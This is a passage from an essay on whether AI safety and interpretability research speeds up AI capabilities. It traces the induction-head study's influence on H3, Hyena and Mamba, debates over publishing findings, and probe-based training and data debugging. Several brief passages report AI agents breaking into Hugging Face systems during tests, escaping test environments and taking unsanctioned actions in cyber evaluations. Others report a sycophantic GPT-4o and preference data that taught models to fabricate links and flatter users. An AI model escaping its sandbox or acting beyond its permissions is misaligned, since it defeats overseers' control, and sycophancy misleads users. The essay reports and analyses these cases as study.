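Other researchers were close to finding the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues cited findings from 2001 that performance follows a power law in the amount of data. They described work from 2017 and 2019 on model size and data size as perhaps the closest to their own. Another group had recently fitted a similar equation combining model size and data size. If OpenAI had never studied the subject, someone else would probably have published much the same curves within a year or two.

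By early 2020, Google had also built large models, Meena and T5, as had Nvidia with MegatronLM and Microsoft with Turing-NLG. But in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern recalls that their results made him think the gains from size were starting to shrink. GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, showed that the gains were not shrinking. Even then, few researchers paid attention. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race because the idea that scale leads to general intelligence was so unpopular.

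The others therefore had the means but may have lacked the conviction. Hao argues that the enormous growth in model size could only have started at OpenAI. Ngo thinks she underestimates how quickly computing was getting cheaper. Gwern estimates that GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, so within a few years many companies could have tried the same thing out of curiosity. One of Ngo's readers guessed, without a calculation, that the safety community had brought AI forward by at most 24 to 48 months. But even a quarter of the lower figure would be six months, far more than the few weeks Christiano estimated for side effects alone.

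The usual defence, that someone else would have done the work, is also weaker when that person would have been another safety researcher. In 2022, people who cared about alignment helped to build the RLHF systems at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Suppose each group correctly thought that stopping would delay such chatbots by only a month, because the other two would carry on. If all three had stopped, the delay might have been a year. Each group could then call its own effect negligible, even though their combined effect was large.

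### Whether other companies would have been less careful

A speed-up might be worth it if the leading companies are more careful than the ones that would otherwise have led. One reader of Ngo's essay argued that if everyone worried about extinction had stayed out of AI, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have kept working on it. Progress would have been slower, the reader said, but no heads of AI companies would have been warning about the danger, and campaigners for a pause would have looked like complete outsiders.

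The safety record of 2026 does not show a clear advantage for companies with safety-minded founders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing, and that Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had escaped test environments. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can't be used to rank the companies, because a more capable model can do more damage in the same test, and a more careful company may look harder for problems and report more of them.

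There is better evidence from DeepMind that safety researchers can change a company from within. A former member of its communications and policy staff who started in 2018 recalled that the company at first told researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal lobbying. The former employee credited later improvements partly to new safety researchers, including Rohin Shah and Irving, whose arrival had also pushed DeepMind into building large language models.

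## How interpretability findings reached new model designs

Safety researchers can influence the design of AI models they don't help build, because engineers elsewhere read their papers. In the best-documented example, Anthropic published a study in March 2022 of how transformers use earlier text. Nine months later, a group based mainly at Stanford University drew on that study to design an alternative to the transformer, and several related designs followed.

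### How an induction head works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, hoped that reverse engineering transformers would help researchers fix safety problems in present models and anticipate them in future ones. They studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts by using what came before. They suspected that induction heads were responsible for most of this ability.

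Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels every token with the token before it. The induction head attends to a token whose label matches the current token, and makes the model more likely to produce that token next.

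Researchers test the same skill with a task called associative recall. The model reads pairs made up of a key and a value, then sees one of the keys again and has to supply its value. For example:

D 7 M 2 R 5 M

The answer is 2, because 2 followed M earlier. The head in the earlier layer labels the 7 with D, the 2 with M and the 5 with R. At the final M, the induction head searches for the label M, finds it on the 2, and predicts 2. The model need not have seen M and 2 together in training, so the same two heads can complete patterns new to it.

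Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and the team called its case "preliminary and indirect".

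Later work supports the narrower claim that models use these heads for recall. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that disabled all the induction heads in three language models. On artificial sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

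### Why early state space models failed at recall

Attention is expensive because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model has to keep information about every token in memory. A state space model avoids this by carrying forward a compressed memory of fixed size, called the state. At each step it computes:

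new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state + D × current token

The model learns the matrices A, B, C and D in training. In most early state space models, these matrices stayed the same whatever the input, so the weight of an earlier token depended on how long ago it had appeared, not on whether it was currently relevant. This works well for smoothly changing signals such as sound, but badly for looking up what followed M.

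*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) showed the weakness with two small tests. In associative recall, two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86% and 78%, while attention scored 100%. In the other test, the model had to repeat whatever had followed a special marker. S4D scored 36% and Gated State Spaces 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not remember the token that came after a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of the text.

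### How H3 supplied the missing abilities

The new design, H3, adds a shifted memory and multiplication. The shifted memory holds the last few tokens and moves them along by one place at each step, so the model has access to what came just before the current token. Multiplication works as a gate, since multiplying a signal by zero blocks it and multiplying by one lets it through.

A simplified version of H3 can solve the example above. One part of the layer deals only with the key M:

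| | D | 7 | M | 2 | R | 5 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token M? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Was the previous token M? (shifted memory) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of this token | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second row × third row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory (running total) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output (first row × long-term memory) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

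In H3, the shifted memory replaces the head that labels each token with its predecessor, and the final multiplication replaces the induction head by outputting the stored value only when the key appears again. H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall and 100% on the marker test.

Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

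| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 alone nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid with two attention layers beat it. A larger hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, also beat GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 5.4 against 5.7 on a standard collection of text. Although pure H3 came close to the transformer in perplexity, it was weaker on a set of language-understanding tasks, where the small model averaged 40%, compared with 51% for a small GPT-Neo and 54% for the small hybrid.

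The main attraction of H3 was that it needs less computation for long inputs. For a text of N tokens, the computation in an attention layer grows with N², and in an H3 layer with N log N. At 1,024 tokens, N² is about 100 times N log N (using base-2 logarithms), and at 32,768 tokens it is more than 2,000 times. The actual difference in computation is smaller, because both designs also do work that grows only in proportion to N. After a prompt of 1,536 tokens, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second across a batch of texts, compared with 520 for a similar transformer. To make training fast as well, Fu and colleagues had to write a new algorithm, unrelated to interpretability, that suited the chips better.

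"Hungry Hungry Hippos", the paper that introduced H3, says that studies of the mechanisms inside language models "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages", meaning the small tests. It also credits linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less computation, for the overall structure and the multiplications, and notes a resemblance to the gates in older recurrent networks.

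### Hyena, Mamba and Based

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 two months later. Hyena alternates multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all earlier tokens, and can repeat the pair any number of times. H3 is the special case with two repetitions. Poli and colleagues chose the design using tests of recall and induction "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They also cited the induction-head study as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computing. Hyena layers ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000.

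The small tests turned out to be too easy. Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models for *Zoology* (2023) and found that models with attention still predicted text better than designs such as H3 and Hyena. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could have predicted by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the text, though these were only 6.4% of all tokens. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size. Earlier tests had required only one recall per sequence and used a tiny vocabulary, whereas ordinary text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances. The researchers found this by comparing the models' errors on different kinds of token, without looking inside the models.

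In Mamba, which appeared the same month, the memory itself responds to what the model reads. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let B, C and the size of each update to the state depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the memory h follows the rule:

new h = (1 − g) × old h + g × current token

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. If g is close to 0, the model ignores the token, and if g is close to 1, it replaces its old memory with the token. This change raised the accuracy of a simple state space model from 18% to 97% on a test that required copying scattered tokens and skipping the filler between them.

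Gu and Dao wrote that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". After training on sequences of 256 tokens, a small Mamba model solved the induction-head task perfectly on sequences of more than a million, while no other method they tested worked beyond twice the training length. On ordinary text, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. But the copying test came from research on recurrent networks, as did the gate that Gu and Dao said their selection rule generalises.

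In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), Simran Arora's group then proved that a recurrent model needs a memory that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text to solve a demanding version of associative recall exactly. The group's own design, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with exact attention over the last 64 tokens or so. Based beat Mamba by 6.2 percentage points on tasks that depend on recall, but full attention remained far ahead on some of them. In one test of extracting facts from documents, a transformer scored 73%, Based 24% and Mamba 13%, all with about 1.3 billion parameters. Interpretability had less influence on this work. The group cited the induction-head study, alongside its own earlier work, for the finding that attention is good at recall and as a source for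 the recall test.

These acknowledgements are not independent. Tri Dao helped develop H3, Hyena and Mamba, and Christopher Ré of Stanford helped develop H3, Hyena and Based. One small network of researchers took up the induction-head study and kept using the tests it had inspired. The stated motivation had changed by *Mamba-3* (2026), whose conclusion presents the improvements, including a richer rule for updating the state, as "theoretically motivated" by the mathematics of state space models.

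### What the new designs do inside

H3's designers worked out in theory how it could solve recall. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether trained models actually solve it that way. They trained small models of several designs on a hard version of associative recall, with 32 pairs in each sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

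To see how a model found its answer, the researchers replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which made the model fail. They then restored the activations from the original sequence between the model's two layers, one position at a time. If restoring them at the value (the 2 in the example above) brings back the right answer, the model must already have stored the link between key and value there, as a transformer with an induction head does. If only restoring them at the final token brings back the answer, the model has finished the lookup in its first layer.

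| Design | Best average probability given to the right answer | Position where restoring activations recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | The value |
| Based | 98.9% | The value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | The final token, in most models |
| DeltaNet (another recurrent design) | 85.3% | The final token |
| Hyena | 29.9% | The final token |
| H3 | 1.8% | None, because it failed to learn the task |

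So H3, the design that followed most directly from the induction-head study, failed a harder version of the test that had inspired it.

Mamba's success depended unexpectedly on the short convolution at the start of each layer, which mixes every token with the three before it. When Aryaman Arora and colleagues removed this step, or narrowed it to the current token, Mamba couldn't learn the task, but including one previous token was enough to make it work. By restoring activations inside the layer, they found that the convolution usually moves information about the key into the token just after the value, so the state space part only has to retrieve it. Mamba therefore performs a kind of induction within a single layer, with the help of a component that Gu and Dao had not presented as the main advance.

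The short convolution also links Mamba to H3, because H3's shifted memory is a short convolution, as Gu and Dao pointed out. Olsson and colleagues had already shown that a transformer with one attention layer could learn induction if it had a convolution covering two tokens. In both later designs, the convolution lets the model see the previous token, which interpretability researchers had said was necessary for induction. This match is the strongest evidence that the original finding contributed substantively to later designs.

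The result doesn't extend to every kind of recall. In a second task, keys and values could be several tokens apart, as they often are in real sentences. Mamba outperformed the other designs on this task and could learn it without short convolutions. It then stored the link at the value, as transformers do. All these experiments used small models and artificial data, so they can't show how much large Mamba models rely on short convolutions to process ordinary text.

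### Other cases and their use in current models

Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of Aryaman Arora's co-authors, listed further cases in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), an essay answering colleagues who thought the field had contributed little to AI's progress. The oldest is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method to trace an existing one's decisions. Three others concern transformers.

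- Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a great deal of attention despite carrying little information. The weights that a head distributes over the tokens must add up to one, so a head that has found nothing useful still has to put its weight somewhere.
- Register tokens are blank tokens that engineers add to the input of image models. Researchers had noticed that these models were using unimportant patches of the picture as scratch space, and the blank tokens provide a better place for it.
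- Positional encodings tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Early versions marked each token's absolute position and coped badly with long texts. Potts credits careful study of transformers and what they learn with producing better schemes, which helped to make today's very long inputs possible.

Models from 2025 use learned attention sinks, register tokens and rotary encodings. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give every attention head a learned sink, which lets the head attend to nothing. Meta's image model DINOv3 has register tokens. Rotary encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, were already part of the standard transformer recipe that Gu and Dao used for comparison in 2023. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 families include models that combine many layers of Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, with a few attention layers. Companies rarely publish the designs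 of their most capable models, so outsiders can't tell how widely those models use such ideas.

Only some of these cases bear on whether safety research speeds up AI. Potts counts "free-form, ad hoc analyses" as interpretability, including work by engineers who were only trying to fix a model. Under a definition that broad, every major innovation almost inevitably owes something to interpretability. Zeiler and Fergus were improving image classifiers years before mechanistic interpretability became a branch of AI safety. The induction-head study does bear on the question, because a company founded to pursue AI safety carried it out and gave safety as the reason.

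### Whether the designs needed the finding

Sceptics say that no major gain in capabilities has depended on interpretability. One interpretability researcher made this argument after H3 alarmed some people in AI safety and added to the debate over publishing such findings. He accepted that designers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew none of those ideas had improved the best models or kept their advantage as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human insight. When a reader asked for exceptions other than attention, someone suggested skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, along with layer normalisation and better positional encodings. Attention, skip connections and layer normalisation are older than Anthropic's research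 on transformers.

Potts replies that a design based on interpretability needn't build in human knowledge. Better positional encodings made no assumptions about language, and enlarging models that used the old encodings would not have been enough. But his own collaborators concede in their study that most advances in language model design come from experiment, with little explanation beyond intuition of why they work.

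A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, since researchers also cite papers to justify choices they have already made. But the induction-head study did influence H3, whose designers took their tests from it, used them to find out what state space models lacked, and added components to supply it. Simran Arora and colleagues likewise explain that associative recall became a tool for designing new models because of the argument that recall predicts in-context learning.

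It is much less clear that anyone needed the finding. Associative recall goes back to 1969 research on memory in neural networks, and researchers were testing recurrent networks on it by 2014. Others were already adapting state space models to language by mid-2022. Gated State Spaces almost completely failed the marker test, but with two attention layers its perplexity was within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid's and better than the transformer's. Its developers had combined it with attention before H3 appeared. Adding a little attention to a state space model, as IBM and Nvidia now do, therefore provides most of what H3 was designed to provide, without any theory of induction heads. Someone comparing models' errors token by token would probably have discovered the recall problem within a year or so, much as the *Zoology* team discovered its harder form.

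The finding most plausibly brought a useful line of research forward by some months. The effect on AGI would be smaller, since transformers still dominate and these designs mainly reduce the compute needed to process long inputs. That reduction matters more now that models reason at length, so the effect may be larger than it seemed in 2022.

H3 resembles the outcome that one reader of Hubinger's account had feared, a new design without a better understanding of the resulting models. It also arrived before the substantial benefits that Olah had expected to come first. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still lacked "a success story to point to" in safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and system prompt, with no help from analysis of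 the model's internal workings. Potts remained optimistic about the long term, but he advised the field to diversify away from safety.

Some critics conclude that exploratory interpretability does more for capabilities than for safety. They argue that more people work on capabilities, where the problems are easier, so capabilities researchers will find more uses for any general discovery. These critics would prefer research aimed narrowly at the values models learn. Defenders answer that broad research can reveal dangers nobody knew to look for. It has also produced some methods for controlling models, such as adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to steer its behaviour.

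Counting successes on each side can mislead because some matter more than others. Engineers already have many ways to make models more capable, so one more idea may add little, while a single workable alignment method could be very valuable. But a rare success on the capabilities side could matter just as much. The researcher who doubted H3's importance also warned that few new designs last, so a handful of failures is weak evidence, and that one lasting improvement inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

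## Whether to publish findings that could help build stronger models

Anthropic published its induction-head study, so the designers of H3 and Hyena could use it as easily as safety researchers could. In April 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether interpretability researchers should keep some findings to themselves. They found no general answer. The decision depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities, which is often hard to predict.

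### The case for publishing and the ways it could backfire

Hobbhahn and Chan began with the benefits of publishing. Alignment is probably hard enough that many people will need to build on one another's work, and only well-connected people see private documents. Newcomers need publications to get noticed, and organisations need them to persuade funders. Conference papers also attract academics who would otherwise never hear of the field, and authors who expect criticism check their results more carefully.

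They then described three ways in which interpretability could advance capabilities.

- A researcher might find an improvement directly, for example if a change meant to make a network easier to read also made it perform better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case.
- A finding might give somebody else the idea for an improvement. They knew of two recent papers on new model designs that the induction-head study had motivated, and the designers had confirmed this.
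- Interpretability tools might save engineers time. Someone training a model to use a particular concept could look inside to see whether it had learned the concept, and adjust the training sooner.

Most progress in AI had come from broad insights and trial and error, and interpretability had contributed very little. This did not reassure Hobbhahn and Chan, who thought that the more a tool helps with alignment, the more it probably helps with capabilities, because both depend on understanding the model. Interpretability might have produced few capability gains only because it wasn't yet good enough to be much use for alignment or capabilities.

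Someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one, because a few findings matter far more than the rest. Hobbhahn and Chan gave the example of a breakthrough on superposition, which might make language models much easier to interpret and also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. Nobody can withdraw such a result once it is on the internet.

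Some findings are risky to publish even if they wouldn't help anyone build stronger models. If researchers release their best tests for deception, companies may train models to pass those tests, and the models may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted to hold some tests in reserve.

### A graded scheme

One proposal, differential publishing, is to share riskier findings with fewer people. Researchers would send the riskiest findings in a private document to a few people they trust. They would post less risky ones on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment. For findings with still lower risk, a public preprint would reach academics, and a paper at a major conference would reach the widest and most varied audience.

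Publishing foundational insights requires the most caution, since they can change how people design or train networks. Publishing probes is less risky, and publishing one more example of a known kind of circuit adds very little risk. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more experienced, but beginners without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

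Only the first level restricts who can read the work. The later levels mostly affect how soon capabilities researchers notice a finding. Anyone can open a forum post, and popular posts spread. Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general rule, circulated widely among academics after he described it on Twitter.

### What other researchers thought

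One of the people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, who gave only the name Richard, favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He thought the harm was so minor a concern that objections probably came from a moral rule against contributing to capabilities rather than an estimate of the effects. Even under that rule, he thought other problems mattered more, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

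Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was more concerned about which projects people choose. He thought that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that valued understanding models over improving their scores, and he accepted that it would include academics who were excited about capabilities. He thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without adding to understanding, but that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse them.

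Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, also thought it was often better to avoid work that was too risky to publish, and that anyone who did pursue it should have no financial stake in the results. He pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable, such as compressing them or forcing information through a bottleneck, make them perform worse. He thought these methods were especially important to publish.

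Lucius Bushnaq, also an interpretability researcher, doubted that the field could avoid danger by choosing safer projects. He thought alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected such understanding to reveal large improvements, because engineers had found current designs mostly by guesswork. He wanted researchers to set up trusted channels immediately, with vetting and legal confidentiality agreements or promises of honour, because building them later would use up time when it was scarcest.

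Nanda and Casper's advice works if researchers can find projects that help alignment much more than capabilities. If Bushnaq is right, the most useful projects are also the most dangerous, and researchers will eventually have to decide what to do with the results.

### Soares's case for eventual secrecy

Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research, and thought that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to change the outcome, it would come across serious capabilities improvements before it made AI safe, so it would have to stop publishing before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely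 with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He added that anyone who wanted AI researchers to keep secrets should start with those who openly publish capabilities research.

A reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's analysis replied that publishing must help safety more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. If ten equally productive interpretability groups stopped sharing their work, each would lose access to 90% of the field's new results, while an AI company would lose one minor source of ideas among many. This is a good argument for publishing the average finding, but a weaker one for publishing a rare finding that would be worth more to companies than most of their own research.

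Another reader replied that interpretability is partly software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. This reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone who trained a model could easily look inside it and did so. Someone else objected that a person who builds AGI from well-understood parts may still not understand the AGI.

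Some readers wanted to bring as many academics as possible into interpretability. One, from the University of Melbourne, had colleagues who were already publishing many capabilities papers. This reader thought that if they moved to interpretability, they would probably choose topics that also helped capabilities, but that this would still be an improvement. A critic of open publication preferred invitation-only workshops. He thought Anthropic's research on transformers was excellent but had probably done harm by inspiring designs such as Hyena.

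These readers also disagreed about the size of the effect. One thought that publishing norms like those Hobbhahn and Chan discussed could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. That is inconsistent with Christiano's estimate that the whole safety field's side effects speed up progress by less than 1%. Trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, however, and one reader of Soares's post wondered whether companies would then turn to interpretability for ideas. If they do, interpretability will affect capabilities more in the future than it has in the past.

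### Two invented findings

Suppose a researcher discovers the circuit that GPT-2 uses to match opening and closing brackets. GPT-2 is an old model that can already match brackets, so explaining how it does this offers little help to anyone building a new one. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme, the researcher can send the result straight to a conference, and Soares would have little reason to object. The finding gives other researchers a worked example, though Casper suspected that much research of this kind was of little use to engineers for improving either safety or capabilities.

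Suppose another researcher develops a theory of superposition that can be used to separate the overlapping signals inside existing models, but also implies that a different architecture would perform as well as a transformer with a third of the compute. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme, the researcher would first circulate the work privately. Richard generally favours publication, although his "almost all" allows for an exception. Nanda called superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thought that understanding it was well worth the side effects on capabilities. By his test, the researcher could publish the theory but might hold back the design. Withholding the design would do little good if a good engineer could work it out from the theory.

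Casper would have wanted the researcher to consider the risk before starting. Bushnaq would share the theory through trusted channels, and Soares would add a promise not to use it to build stronger models.

The choice depends more on how much of the safety benefit remains when the work is shared only privately than on how soon somebody else would find the cheaper architecture. Until somebody does, secrecy holds back the public benefit as well as the harm, so a longer delay makes the choice more important without showing which option is better. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit of any project comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. Secrecy therefore sacrifices relatively little of the benefit if the trusted circle includes most of that community, but if it includes only the researcher's friends, most of the people who could use the theory for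 safety won't have it.

The researcher's employer also matters, because private circulation at an AI company can keep the design from competitors while leaving the company's own engineers free to use it. A 2023 essay on the dangers of interpretability describes a hypothetical laboratory that never releases its findings. Such a laboratory couldn't help anyone make AI safer unless it broke that rule, and even if it shared its work with only a few leading companies, they might use it to strengthen their models. Soares's network deals with this problem only if its members' promise also binds their employers.

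### What research groups have done since

Hobbhahn put the graded scheme into practice at Apollo Research, the organisation he heads, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research (2023) divides projects into secret ones, known only to selected people, private ones, open to all staff and some outsiders, and public ones. Every new project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. The director decides by default. Conjecture had a similar system, with the same three labels, for discoveries that could speed up AGI.

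In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that researchers can almost always find a story in which their work helps. Keeping findings secret by default partly addresses this, because a researcher who wants to publish must first persuade someone else. But if that person is the organisation's director, the check is not fully independent, because the director also gains from a well-received paper.

In a 2023 job advertisement, Apollo Research said it was not yet publicly discussing a new approach to mechanistic interpretability "due to potential infohazard concerns", meaning that the information itself might be dangerous. Bushnaq co-led the work. In December 2024, Apollo planned to release a draft about a new interpretability method early the next year, but did not say whether this was the same approach (Apollo Research, 2024). Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and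 Conflicts of Interest* (2025) keeps the strictest level as the default for new projects.

Timaeus, a group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how structure forms in neural networks, was at first cautious about publishing. In the discussion of *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), the group said that its policy was "not publish-by-default" and that it decided project by project, though it did not think its projects at the time posed a significant risk. In 2026 its researchers joined Geoffrey Irving and others from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether the work could be misused. Its founders think this will make collaboration with other organisations more fruitful. They also believe superintelligence may arrive within a few years, which would leave little time for slow exchanges of ideas.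 Soares might draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast, since he expected the need for secrecy to grow as the field approached success.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability, which it uses to guide how models learn. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), the company said it expected to release substantial amounts of its interpretability research. It also denied trying to create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Goodfire listed several new papers over the next two months.

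The large AI companies have a stronger commercial reason for secrecy. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the company had made publishing harder. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The aim was to protect Google's competitive position. Such an embargo slows rivals, but DeepMind can still use the findings in its own models.

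Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It published its interpretability research much more freely, and one participant in the debate that year called it the field's biggest publisher. The same participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company build stronger models. Another thought the team probably chose its own research directions. Neither had direct evidence, and outsiders can't tell from the published papers who was right, because a company can use a finding internally whether or not it publishes it.

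## Using interpretability to train and debug models

Interpretability methods can help an AI company improve the models it already has, even if they never inspire a new network design. Engineers can use them to look for the cause of a fault inside a model, choose training data by what it will teach, adjust the model's activations while it runs, or score its answers during further training. Such time-saving tools were mostly a prospect when Hobbhahn and Chan discussed them in 2023, but by 2026 Goodfire was building a commercial platform around them.

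### Finding faults in training data

Post-training often teaches a model things that nobody intended, and developers usually find out by testing the finished model. During direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, OLMo 2 7B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. DPO is a post-training method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as RLHF does, but without a separate reward model.

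Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* used a probe to flag the training pairs responsible for a harmful behaviour. Removing those pairs and retraining the model reduced the behaviour by 63% with no loss of general performance. Swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the same pairs instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests many of the labels were the wrong way round.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, describes a method meant to catch such faults before training. The researchers run the preference data through the model and record which concepts it represents as it processes each answer. They predict that training will move the model towards the concepts typical of preferred answers and away from those typical of rejected ones. These predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned (R² of 0.9).

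The researchers mainly used Dolci, Ai2's public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. Training on it improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests presented as fiction, such as how a character in a thriller might make a pistol fully automatic. In the pairs responsible, the preferred answer went along with the request and the rejected one refused. After the researchers corrected for these pairs, training improved performance by a similar amount without weakening refusals. They also found a group of pairs that rewarded stories about flatulence killing fish in a pond, a fault that nobody would have thought to test for.

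Training on Dolci also taught models to invent web links and to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire could reduce these behaviors but not remove them.

The method needs access to the training data. Ai2 publishes its preference data, intermediate models and training recipes, so Goodfire could change one component and measure the effect. The large companies keep theirs private, so they can use such tools on their own models but outside safety researchers can't. The repairs also help the product as much as safety. A developer whose data raised test scores but weakened refusals used to have to choose between higher scores and stronger refusals, and debugging makes it possible to have both.

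### Training a model to hallucinate less

Goodfire has also used probes to supply the training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model's activations often contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answer. If a probe can detect those signs, developers can reward the model for acting on them.

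The team worked with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out every checkable claim in Gemma's answers and searched the web to see whether the evidence supported it. The team used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the checkable claims, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it would score a random hallucination higher than a random supported claim 94% of the time.

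The probes then monitor the model as it writes. If it gives the wrong year for a treaty, for example, and the second probe puts the probability of a hallucination above the 70% threshold, the system opens a separate exchange and prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. A retraction only has to tell the reader what is doubtful, while a correction has to supply the right fact. The system can insert the result into the answer, so that the model can see its own correction as it writes the rest.

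For the reinforcement learning, the team trained two more probes, one to judge retractions and one to judge corrections, again using Gemini's verdicts. The reward multiplies three scores:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scored each correction for legibility and relevance. The reward multiplied these scores by the probe's score, so a garbled correction earned little even if the probe scored it highly. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a clear correction might earn 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a garbled one 0.1 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.09. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model being trained could raise its score only by changing what it wrote.

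With the full system, which also generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose the best, hallucinations fell by 58%. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

- 10 disappeared because training had made the model more accurate.
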